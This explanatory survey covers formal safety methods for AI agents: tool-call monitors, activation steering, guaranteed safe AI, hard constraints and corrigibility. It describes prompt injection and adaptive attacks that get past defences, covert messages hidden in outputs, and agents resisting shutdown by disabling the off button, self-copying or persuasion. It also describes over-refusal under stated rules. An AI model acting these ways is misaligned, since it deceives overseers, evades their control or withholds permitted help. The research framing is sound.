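Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, "action confirmed", which only records the user's approval. A rule can require the agent to call this tool before deleting anything. But because the agent makes the call itself, the proof guarantees only that the agent recorded an approval, not that the user gave one.

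The tests of Agent-C simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. They consisted of 165 ordinary tasks and 34 hostile ones, in which the user tried to get the agent to do something forbidden. Each cell in the table gives the result without Agent-C, then with it.

| Model and setting | Ordinary tasks with no rule broken | Ordinary tasks completed with no rule broken | Hostile tasks in which the agent did the harm |
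|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0%, 100% | 76.5%, 80.5% | 29.4%, 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0%, 100% | 42.0%, 43.5% | 11.8%, 0% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9%, 100% | 71.0%, 73.6% | 3.9%, 0% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3%, 100% | 38.0%, 42.8% | 2.0%, 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7%, 100% | 25.5%, 53.3% | 13.7%, 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3%, 100% | 17.3%, 35.8% | 5.9%, 0% |

The third column counts a task as completed only if the agent broke no rule, so an unrestricted agent that finished a task by breaking a rule got no credit. Although the column seems to show that the rules made the agents better at their work, it may therefore hide a drawback. An agent using Qwen3-32B took 44% longer per ordinary task with Agent-C than without it.

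Kamath and colleagues also wrote the same policies in AgentSpec. With Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec kept 84% of the ordinary shop tasks and 79% of the airline tasks free of violations. It completed 38.7% of the airline tasks within the rules, slightly more than Agent-C's 35.8%.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) measures more directly how much monitoring impairs ordinary work. Its monitor, ContrAgent, applies Schneider's approach to tool calls. The rules use the operators "always", "eventually", "next" and "until", and each rule states assumptions about the environment separately from what the agent must do. A computer turns the rules into automata that either check calls as the agent makes them or evaluate a recording afterwards.

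ContrAgent treats safety and liveness differently. If a rule allows an agent to issue a refund only after approval, the monitor blocks any unapproved refund. If a rule requires a confirmation message to eventually follow each refund, no finite sequence of calls can permanently violate it, so the monitor keeps the obligation open. At the end of the session, the monitor reminds the agent of any confirmation it hasn't sent and records a violation if the agent still doesn't send it.

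Xiao and colleagues tested an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each of seven kinds of customer service. They separately measured how often the agent completed permitted tasks and how often forbidden ones were correctly blocked.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the model's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
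| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Stating the rules in the instructions made the agent refuse many tasks that the rules allowed. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, this method also blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, down from 94%, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. Under ContrAgent, the weaker model completed 68% of permitted tasks, down from 90%, because blocking bad calls doesn't make a weak agent more capable.

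The rules were less complete than these results suggest. Xiao and colleagues also tested them on 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from a range of models, and the rules caught about 75%. Almost all the misses were due to gaps in the rules, not to errors in reading the calls. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software.

They also tested the monitor on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Their rules blocked tool calls whose target, such as the recipient of a payment, came from such a source, unless the target was on a list of legitimate ones. In recorded runs from 22 models, the rules lowered the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Part of the list came from the benchmark's own descriptions of how to do each task correctly, which a real company wouldn't have. In 82%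 of the attacks that got through, the agent made no malicious call at all. Some of these attacks only distracted the agent from its task, and others affected only the text of its reply, which a monitor of tool calls doesn't cover.

### Reachability and barrier functions on generated text

Rules for text are harder to write than rules for tool calls. "The agent never issues a refund above $42" refers to a number in a known place, but "the model never writes anything harmful" becomes a safety property only when someone specifies which texts are harmful. Several groups of control researchers use a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples, to make this distinction. They treat the language model as a system that changes over time and must stay out of the region the classifier marks as harmful.

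A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the layers of its neural network convert the text so far into long lists of numbers called activations. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) uses the activations at one layer for the latest token as the state. These are a fixed-size summary of the exact state, which would include the model's stored data about every earlier token and so would grow with the text. Two texts with the same summary could still continue differently.

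A classifier for offensive language, trained on about 58 million tweets, defines the bad set. Karnik and Bansal train a neural network to estimate a value function, the lowest score that the text will reach if the model continues without interference. A negative value means that the text will become offensive. Unlike in the car's backward reachable tube, an intervention may still work. When the estimated value is too low, their method, BRT-Align, tries small random changes to the activations and keeps the one with the highest value.

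On Llama 2 7B, one version of the monitor flagged 98% of the texts that ended up offensive, but also 25% of those that did not. About 14% of the model's responses on one test set were offensive, and at that rate roughly three in five alarms would be false. For prompts that had led to offensive text, steering made 54% to 85% of the responses acceptable, depending on the model. These results are measurements rather than proofs, and the classifier that defined the bad set also scored them.

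One of their examples shows that steering with such a classifier can turn a meaningful text into nonsense. The original response asked readers how they would feel if they were a child who had been raped. After steering, it asked how they would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". The steered text is less offensive, but the original was arguably not harmful.

Other researchers use control barrier functions. Karnik and Bansal describe an earlier method, by Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), that uses one to constrain next-token probabilities. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) note in *BarrierSteer* that earlier barriers came from classifiers that read the text, which can slow generation considerably. They instead learn the barrier functions from the model's activations, which again serve as the state.

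People or automatic classifiers label whole responses for training. If a response is harmful, every token in it counts as unsafe, including a harmless opening such as "Here are the steps". The learned bad set therefore includes activations that come before harmful text, somewhat like a backward reachable set. When the activations for a new token cross the learned boundary, the method makes the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition.

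Tran and colleagues prove that this change satisfies the condition, so the set is forward invariant under a simple local model of how the activations move. In that model, the controller can push the activations in any direction by any amount. With such an unlimited input, almost any function can serve as a control barrier function, so the proof is the easy part of the problem. The hard part is making sure that the learned boundary separates harmful text from harmless text. Tran and colleagues assume that it does, and they state that their guarantees depend on this assumption and do not extend to the worst case for generated text.

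The evidence about the text itself again consists of measured rates. The method was tested on harmful requests that were not in its training data. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded without the method and with it. The first set of attacks used nine techniques that had also supplied training data, while the second set adapted to the defence.

| Model | Nine known techniques | Adaptive attack |
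|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5%, 0% | 70%, 53% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2%, 0.8% | 74%, 19.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1%, 1.3% | 72%, 1.6% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9%, 0.7% | 62%, 24.8% |

The large gap between the two columns for three of the models suggests that many harmful responses lie on the side of the boundary that the method treats as safe. An attacker who looks for them can often find them.

General knowledge scores hardly changed, but Qwen2 1.5B's score on school mathematics fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. A stronger setting cut the adaptive attack's success rate on that model to 2.7%, but it also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 28% to 77% and lowered its general knowledge score from 56% to 38%. Researchers are still developing such methods. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026), for example, applies barrier Lyapunov functions, which control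 engineers use to keep a system's outputs within fixed limits.

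## The proposal to prove AI systems safe

A monitor can stop an agent from making an unapproved payment, but rules about tool calls do not cover the effects a permitted call has on the world. Proving that an agent will not cause bad effects requires a description of how its actions affect the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed building AI systems around such a description. The paper's 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who worked on the ACAS Xu proofs. They argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance about very capable AI, because testers may miss serious failures and an AI system may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

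### The three components

A guaranteed safe AI system has an environment model (the paper calls it a "world model"), a safety specification and a verifier. The environment model predicts what would happen after each output of the AI. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier works out how far the AI meets the specification if the environment model is right, and produces a guarantee that others can check.

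In the formal version, a policy π gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything the AI has observed and done so far. The environment model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and environment model. The verifier calculates or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range.

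The environment model returns a set of distributions because its designers may not know the exact probabilities. Suppose a robot carries soup across a floor that may be wet or dry, and the designers know only that the chance of a spill is between 1% and 5% per trip. If ψ is the highest chance of a spill that the environment model allows, then ψ = 0.05. The robot then meets a limit of 10% but fails a limit of 3%, even if the floor is dry.

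The guarantee can be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate that is certain to approach the right answer as the computer runs longer. This is much weaker, because at any given moment the computer may not have found the worst cases.

They rank the ways of building each component by how much safety each way would provide if it worked. The table shows the highest level of each ranking, the lowest level and one in between.

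| Component | Weakest | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment model | None, so the assumptions are implicit in the training data | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | None | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Everything that humans might want, in all contexts |
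| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automated tests that adapt to the system's responses | A proven limit on the chance of failure, with a proof that people can read |

The verifier can check each output before it takes effect instead of analysing the AI itself, so the AI may be a neural network that nobody understands. A shield has the same advantage, but its environment model can be very coarse, whereas the model in this proposal has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest watching for signs that the environment model is wrong, and handing control to a simpler backup system if any appear.

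### A broader meaning of "safety"

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues explain that by "safety" they mean "the most important specifications of correct behaviour", not the strict sense used in formal methods, for which they cite Alpern and Schneider.

This allows much that the strict sense of safety excludes. One example in the paper is a household robot that must clean rooms and fetch things as well as avoid hurting people. Without a deadline, "the room eventually gets clean" is a liveness property, and a robot that never moved would fail this requirement. The paper also allows hyperproperties and limits on probability.

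Dalrymple and colleagues use "specification" more narrowly than formal methods does, where a specification can forbid anything. They require it to express society's criteria for acceptable risk, which they think people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. They also require that a system could in principle satisfy it completely. "Keep the risk below one in a million" meets this requirement, but "make as much money as possible" does not, because an AI pursuing it would always have a reason to make more.

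The broader sense of safety is closer to what people want from an AI system, but it includes requirements that a monitor cannot enforce by halting the system, so the verifier has to analyze the whole policy.

### An AI that never harms anyone

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that never takes an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. Proving that an AI behaves this way requires defining "harm", "cause" and "plausibly", and the state has to include whatever the definitions refer to. The state would need variables for people's bodies, and also for their money or reputations if losing those counts as harm.

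An appendix to the paper offers a starting point for defining harm. It gives every possible outcome a score between 0 and 1, and sets a default score for what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if the outcome scores below the default and some alternative action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose a care robot gives a patient medicine A, which cures an illness but causes a rash. Full health scores 1, the rash 0.7 and the untreated illness 0.2, and the default is 0.9. The rash scores below the default, but if the only alternative was to give nothing, the robot did no harm, because the patient would have been worse off. If the robot could have given medicine B, which cures the illness without a rash, giving A was harmful. If we lower the default to 0.6, giving A is harmless even when B is available. Someone has to choose the scores, the default and the list of alternatives,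 and a proof would be equally valid for any choice.

Doing nothing can also be harmful under this definition. If the robot gives no medicine, the patient ends up at 0.2, which is worse than the outcome with medicine A, so the robot can't meet the specification by withholding treatment. A record of what happened isn't enough to determine whether the robot caused harm, because harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. The environment model has to supply those alternatives too.

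"Plausibly" needs a threshold, such as a probability of one in a million. The designers must decide whether the threshold applies to each action or to a year of operation, and how long after an action to keep looking for harm. For a chatbot that gives advice, the environment model would also have to predict who will follow the advice and what will happen as a result.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge most of these difficulties. They describe applying their definition in a complex environment model as "to put it mildly, a challenge". They also warn that if designers use a substitute for harm that is easier to measure, it may work in ordinary situations but fail once a powerful AI optimises for it.

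### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs need complete rules, which sciences such as biology don't have. Even with complete rules, a proof about a particular situation would need detailed data about its initial conditions. Dickson's example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no guarantee that the spacecraft would land, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the software.

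Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that an environment model needs to be sound but not exact. The model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that is true, a proof can rely on it even when the actual temperature and some details of the starting conditions are unknown. Reachability tools already use overestimates of this kind.

Ammann also mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The engineers found the soft rubber of the bat hard to simulate, so they approximated it with three extra springs, and the robot still beat human players. This shows that a rough simulation can be useful, but a guarantee would need a proven limit on the approximation's error, and Ammann points out that nobody has proved one.

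The two also disagree about machines that make DNA. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body in molecular detail. Ammann proposes a cruder test of whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell by interacting with proteins on the cell's surface. If none could, the virus can't infect people. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, because they need to enter cells.

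The cruder test needs less calculation because it covers only infection. Dalrymple and colleagues' specification for DNA screening also covers toxic chemicals, which can do damage without any virus entering a cell. Each further route to harm would need its own test, and someone would have to think of that route first.

Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, proposes a version that avoids the biology. A board of experts keeps a list of permitted sequences, and the machine must refuse to make any others. "The machine never makes a sequence that is not on the list" is a safety property in the strict sense, and engineers could plausibly prove it for a well-designed machine. The property does not cover whether the listed sequences are harmless, so judging that remains the board's responsibility.

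### Whether the problem has only moved

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that even with an environment model, a specification and a verifier, one still has to show that the model matches the world, so the original problem has only moved. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, likes formal verification but would rather people spent the time listing the dangers directly and asking why each would or would not occur.

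Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much a proof weakens when the environment model may be wrong. Suppose the AI provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The AI then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and the plan has 500 steps, the guaranteed probability falls from 100% to about 61%.

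The formula supports Hatfield-Dodds's point, because the proof doesn't supply ε. Someone has to estimate from observation how often the environment model is wrong, and observations are scarcest in the new situations that a very capable AI might create.

Ammann and the 2024 paper both reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that with theirs, the assumptions are at least written down where outsiders can challenge them. Developers could also reuse an environment model and a specification for many AI systems instead of building new ones each time. These are real advantages, but the written assumptions could still be false, and outsiders could also inspect Hatfield-Dodds's list of dangers.

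The paper also argues that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate environment models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because the AI's knowledge of the world might be accurate but impossible for people to audit. A guarantee also has to cover every plan the AI might try, which is harder than finding one dangerous plan that works.

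Hatfield-Dodds also objects that the weights of even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, are far beyond what verification tools can handle. By comparison, each ACAS Xu network had 300 ReLUs. The objection is a good reason not to try to prove properties of the network itself, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that checks only outputs.

Ammann thinks the approach suits areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but doesn't consider it promising for chatbots or for problems that depend on what particular people decide to do. The approach is meant to let people get useful work from an AI that is too dangerous to deal with directly, by containing the AI rather than changing its goals.

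### Short guarantees and hidden messages

Dickson expects any guarantees about the physical world to cover only short periods. Ammann answers that short guarantees can be enough if a reliable backup is available, and describes a design called the black-box simplex architecture. For a car, the backup might be a simple controller that can only brake. Before each step, the verifier checks that the car could still stop in time if the main controller stayed in charge for two more steps. If not, the backup takes over. This design doesn't require proving anything about the main controller's behavior beyond those two steps.

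The design relies on a backup that works from every state the verifier permits. Brakes do this for a car, but there may be no equivalent for an AI that gives advice or publishes information, because nobody can make people forget what they have read.

An AI could also hide a message or a harmful effect in an output that passes every check. If a problem has 1,024 acceptable solutions, the AI's choice among them can carry ten bits of information. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. Where this is too strict, designers could instead limit the number of acceptable solutions.

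### Software that meets its specification and still causes an accident

Even if the environment model is accurate and the proof is correct, the specification may require the wrong behavior. Nancy Leveson has long argued that software can meet all its requirements and still cause an accident, and that making each component more reliable does not prevent such accidents.

One of Leveson's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, the sensors in the legs briefly produced the signal that normally indicated a landing when the legs unfolded during the descent, and the software responded by shutting down the engines while the lander was still well above the ground. According to Leveson, the legs and the software both worked as specified, and the accident came from an interaction that the designers had not considered.

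A proof that the software met its requirements would not have prevented the crash, but a proof about the whole spacecraft might have. That proof would have needed the specification "the engines never stop while the lander is high above the ground" and an environment model that included the false signal. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying safety for the whole system, since it can be easier to say what a car must not hit than to define correct image recognition. But the engineers would still have had to know about the false signal to include it in the model.

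Gaps in a specification may matter more when the system is an AI, because an AI that searches through many plans for one that passes the verifier is more likely to find a gap if one exists. The lander's software did not search for ways around its requirements.

Ammann replies that other approaches to AI safety face the same problem, and that a written specification at least lets many people look for mistakes. The specification also only has to describe the states that the system must not enter, rather than everything people value. Those states are easier to specify for a power grid than for a conversation.

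*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, has separate terms for the two tasks. Verification is checking whether the developers built the system correctly. Validation, which Leveson's objection is about, is checking whether they built the right system.

The document includes "guaranteed safety by design" among its priorities, and describes it as designing systems guaranteed to meet their specification, or to meet it with a guaranteed probability. It lists three lines of research. The first is to turn part of what an AI has learned into ordinary code that people can verify, as a physicist might program a method for steering a rocket. The second is to build larger systems from small verified parts, starting with the hardware. The third is to develop environment models with formal guarantees, which the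 document says "remain challenging to construct". It describes all this as research still to be done, and notes that a guarantee might cover only some parts of a system.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of the proposal is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to build an AI "gatekeeper" that would check other AI systems' outputs against an environment model and a specification, and to show that it worked in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. The organisers hoped this would persuade people that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) described nine teams that would work on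 quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems.

ARIA has since changed much of this plan. It first cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that commercial AI had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. The money went to the programme's mathematical tools instead.

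ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its applications work to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the organisers had started from the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which proved false. Ammann, who has taken over from Dalrymple as director, gives another reason in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026): timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

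The original plan was to guarantee that an AI's actions would have acceptable effects in the world. In the new cybersecurity projects, AI helps to write software and proofs, and the guarantees apply to the software instead. This avoids much of Dickson's objection, since a computer is far easier to describe precisely than a human body. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to produce verified software, but says it is no substitute for work on AI safety, because people will still build generally capable AI.

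ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. According to Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), teams will work in eight-week periods, and independent testers will attack each period's work. ARIA has not yet listed any results.

ARIA funds 22 theory projects to develop languages for environment models, specifications and proofs. One applied team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes involved, and is now working with companies to test and expand its tools. This earlier work has produced some useful foundations, but it does not yet show that anyone can guarantee the safety of a powerful AI acting in the physical world.

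### What AI-written proofs have changed

Formal verification has always taken a lot of work, mainly because people had to find the proofs. Ammann reports that verifying the seL4 kernel took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. At 220 working days a year, each person verified between one and two lines per day.

AI can now do much of this work. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean, and AI systems have since written machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics. For software, Kaashoek and Zeldovich's largely AI-written proof of the 6,657-line xv6 kernel took 102 days. Even if both researchers worked on it every day, that is about 33 lines per person per day, about twenty times the rate for seL4. The comparison is rough, because xv6 is a teaching system, the two projects proved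 different things, and the figure excludes the cost of running the AI. Still, a difference this large suggests that finding proofs now takes much less human effort.

How well AI does this depends on the proof language. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, in which general-purpose AI models had to write a program and prove that it met the specification. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one language, 44% in another and 27% in a third.

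In 2026, the Lean team also used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. They proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original data. This property is important, but a program that just copied every file unchanged would have it too. Ruling out that program takes another requirement, such as one on the size or format of the compressed file.

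The evidence that AI can help people choose the right requirements is much weaker. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested in 2024 that AI could propose specifications, criticise them, and find cases that two candidate specifications treat differently. For the compression library, an AI might point out that the copying program passes one version of the specification and fails another, and ask which version the developers meant. Ammann wants AI to assist in this way but not to take over, because an AI that wrote the environment model alone could introduce errors or pursue its own aims.

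This human work becomes more important as AI takes over the search for proofs. The 2026 thesis explains that trust then depends on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people need to examine carefully. A proof checker can't detect an unreasonable assumption, as the crash-recovery theorem for xv6 showed.

Safeguarded AI is funding tools to help people examine specifications by showing them unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The thesis describes these abilities as goals and gives no measurements of how often such tools catch a mistake. In the 2026 letter about the cybersecurity projects, Ammann writes that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

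## How alignment writers use "safe", compared with the formal meaning

Few alignment writers define "safety" as carefully as Dalrymple and colleagues did. We can compare a writer's use of the word with its formal meaning by asking what event the writer wants to rule out, in which executions, and how certain we have to be that it won't happen.

### At most a 50% chance of disaster

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment non-profit, gave an unusually exact definition of "safe" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of thinking that people can. Following the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares calls an AGI safe if deploying it carries at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

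"This AGI never kills more than a billion people" is a safety property in the formal sense, because a violation would happen at a definite moment, when the death toll passed a billion, and nothing later could undo it. But Soares's definition doesn't require an AGI to have this property, since an AGI with a 40% chance of killing everyone would count as safe. The definition only limits the probability of the disaster, and a limit on a probability is not a safety property. No one has an environment model from which to calculate that probability, so the 40% is how strongly a well-informed person should expect the disaster.

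Soares set the bar this low because he thinks that current techniques would make disaster almost certain, and that nearly all the difficulty is therefore in reducing that chance at all. He doubts that anyone will prove much about the AI systems that matter. He also expects that a team that reached 50% with a useful AGI would have solved most of the alignment problem and could soon do much better. He compares this to a probabilistic circuit, which uses random bits and sometimes gives a wrong answer. Once such a circuit is right 51% of the time, making it more reliable is usually easy.

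The standard way to make a circuit more reliable is to run it many times and take the majority answer. If the errors are independent, about 13,500 runs raise the chance of a correct answer from 51% to 99%. Nobody can deploy a dangerous AGI that many times and take the majority result, so the comparison depends on Soares's other claim, that a team able to reach 50% would already understand the problem well. That may be true, but it is a forecast about research and doesn't provide a way to check a particular system.

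Soares also objects to the term "AI safety". He says people take it to mean that a safe but useless AGI would be a success, or that nobody should ever take a risk. We can already build AI that won't destroy the world, so he also requires the AGI to be capable enough to end the period in which somebody else's AGI could cause a catastrophe.

Formal methods deals with the first complaint in much the same way. A lift that never moves obeys the door rule, so its specification also includes a liveness property. The second complaint is harder to answer in formal terms, because a system either has a safety property or lacks it, however much good a violation would do. Soares wants to accept some risk when the benefits are large enough, as ordinary engineers do, which requires probabilities and values as well as a list of forbidden events.

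### Claude's hard constraints

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models on January 21, 2026. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, on the University of Oxford's website, Shany describes an 84-page document with two kinds of guidance about actions. Hard constraints list actions that Claude should refrain from, and other parts give considerations for Claude to weigh when it decides what to do. Shany notes that many parts state broad principles instead of clear-cut rules, and lists the hard constraints among the more concrete tools.

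The hard constraints are the part that resembles a safety property. For example, one rule might be that Claude never helps anyone make a biological weapon. The bad event is Claude giving that help, and a bad prefix ends with the message containing it. The rule covers every conversation and allows no exceptions.

A rule of this kind forbids actions by Claude rather than states of the world. Claude cannot break the rule "Claude never helps anyone make a biological weapon" by doing nothing, whereas "nobody makes a biological weapon" could become false while Claude did nothing, just as a tank can overflow while its controller does nothing. Refusing a request therefore satisfies every rule of this form at once, so no two of them can conflict.

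The drawback of this consistency is that a Claude that refuses everything follows such rules as well as a useful one does. If someone asks whether two medicines are dangerous together, gets no answer, and takes both, Claude has done nothing forbidden, although the person is worse off. Any reason to answer has to come from the considerations that Claude weighs. Those considerations are not a liveness property either, since "be helpful" doesn't specify an event that must eventually happen.

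It also matters which executions a rule covers. A rule against helping to undermine human oversight could apply only to what users ask for, or also to what Claude does on its own initiative, such as secretly saving a copy of its weights before Anthropic retrains it. A reader can infer the likely intention, but an automaton that enforced the rule would need its scope defined in advance.

Anthropic uses "never" in the constitution to state a requirement, not to report how well Claude complies. In the terms of guaranteed safe AI, the constitution contains part of a specification but no verifier. Training gives a model a tendency to follow a rule, and testers then measure how strong that tendency is.

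### Weld and Etzioni's planning agents

Researchers proposed rules of this form for AI agents long before there were language models. Weld and Etzioni asked in *The First Law of Robotics* (1994) how an agent could obey the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not injure a human being. Their agents were planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal. In one example, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent does it by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up.

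In "The First Law of Robotics" (1994), Weld and Etzioni considered having the agent prove, in a general logic of time, that each action was harmless, but judged this computationally intractable. Instead they let users write constraints of the form dont-disturb(C), where C is a statement such as "this file is on tape or still exists". If C is true of a file at the start, it must still be true of that file after every action. They call an agent "safe" if it guarantees to obey all these constraints, which take priority over direct orders.

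This is a safety property in the formal sense, provided that the state records which files satisfied C at the start. The first action that makes C false for one of those files completes a bad prefix. The agent doesn't have to repair existing violations. If the constraint protects a person's private files and one is already public, the agent may leave it public. Weld and Etzioni chose this definition so that no set of constraints could contradict itself. A plan with no actions satisfies all of them, just as a refusal satisfies Claude's hard constraints.

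The planner tests each action before adding it to the plan. Suppose it considers deleting a file called paper.tex, which would violate the constraint unless the file is on tape. Weld and Etzioni give the planner four possible responses:

1. Go ahead, if the effect was already true at the start. This would apply if paper.tex didn't exist.
2. Prevent the effect, if it happens only under some condition that the planner can make false. Deletion has no such condition.
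3. Make the effect harmless, here by copying the file to tape first.
4. Reject the action and look for another way to free up space.

If no safe plan exists, the agent should refuse the order. Each test is fast, taking time proportional to the number of the action's effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. The whole search can be slower, because the planner may have to look much further for a safe plan, and in some cases the search never ends.

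They also defined a weaker constraint, restore(C), for tidiness. For instance, a file that was compressed at the start should be compressed again when the agent finishes. This resembles Floyd's partial correctness, since it concerns only the plan's final state. The user's orders take priority over tidiness, so an agent may leave a file uncompressed if that is the only way to do what the user asked.

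All of this assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about the initial state, that each action has exactly the predicted effects, and that nothing but the agent changes the world. An agent that stands still in such a world can do no damage. But Asimov's law also forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction, so an agent can violate the law by standing still. Weld and Etzioni discussed extending their constraints to cover inaction and saw serious problems. An agent might turn down useful work to spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent, and they guessed that users would find such an agent "extremely annoying".

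The paper reappeared as Weld and Etzioni (2009) in a volume on safety and security in multi-agent systems. The 1994 version ended with open questions, including how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information, and how agent safety relates to the software safety that Leveson studied. AgentSpec and ContrAgent apply similar rules to tool calls, in that software checks a proposed action against a list of prohibitions before carrying it out. These rules don't need a complete description of the world because they mostly restrict the calls themselves.

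### Whether people can still stop an AI

Many alignment researchers want people to be able to switch an AI off, but whether this is a safety property in the formal sense depends on the wording. "It stops within ten seconds of the command" is a safety property because it sets a deadline. Without a deadline, "It eventually stops after the command" is a liveness property. An agent could satisfy both requirements by disconnecting its off button, since no command would ever reach it.

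The requirement that "people can always still stop it" rules this out, but it is a claim about possible futures. If nobody presses the stop button all day, a record of only the agent's actions and any button presses will look the same whether or not the button worked. The requirement concerns what would have happened if someone had pressed the button at any moment that day, so it depends on executions that branch off from the one that took place. It is therefore a hyperproperty and cannot be checked from a single execution.

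We can turn the shutdown requirement into a rule about single states. A state is stoppable if pressing the button in that state would lead to shutdown, and the system must never enter a state that isn't stoppable. The stoppable states then form a safe set, like the states in which a car still has room to brake. Deciding which states are stoppable requires an environment model that predicts what would happen if someone pressed the button. It may be easy to model whether a wire is intact, but it is harder to model whether the agent has started copies of itself on other computers, and harder still to model whether it has talked the person in charge out of pressing the button.

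### Nayebi's corrigible agent

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a label of this kind as part of a design for an agent. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi starts from five criteria that Soares and three colleagues set out in 2015. They differ a good deal when we classify them by the definitions used so far:

| Criterion | What kind of requirement it is |
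|---|---|
| The agent shuts down when asked | A safety property with a deadline, a liveness property without one |
| It doesn't stop people from pressing the button | A rule about actions, but deciding which actions break it takes an environment model |
| It doesn't try to get its own button pressed | The same, if "try" refers to what an action is likely to cause |
| Any agents it creates also obey these rules | The same rules applied to more agents, which the state must then include |
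| Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal as well as it can | A comparison with what other policies would achieve, so not a property of one execution |

An agent that maximises a single reward has a reason to resist shutdown whenever it expects more reward from continuing. Nayebi proves that no single reward can satisfy all five criteria across a class of environments that contain an off switch, a way for the agent to permanently replace its own reward with a higher one, and disasters that the reward wrongly counts as good.

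Nayebi's alternative is to give the agent five scores, weighted so that the more important ones always outweigh the less important ones. The simplest version has one round, in which the agent can act, propose an action and wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. The scores reward it, in order of priority, for waiting, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, leaving other options open, and doing its task.

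Suppose the task is worth between −1 and 1, and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. Waiting scores 7 and acting without permission scores −7, a difference of 14. By acting, the assistant could gain at most 8 points on truthfulness, 3 on leaving options open and 2 on the task. It could gain nothing on the off switch, because waiting already gets the best possible score there. The total gain is at most 13, which is less than the 14 points lost, so under the best policy the assistant always waits.

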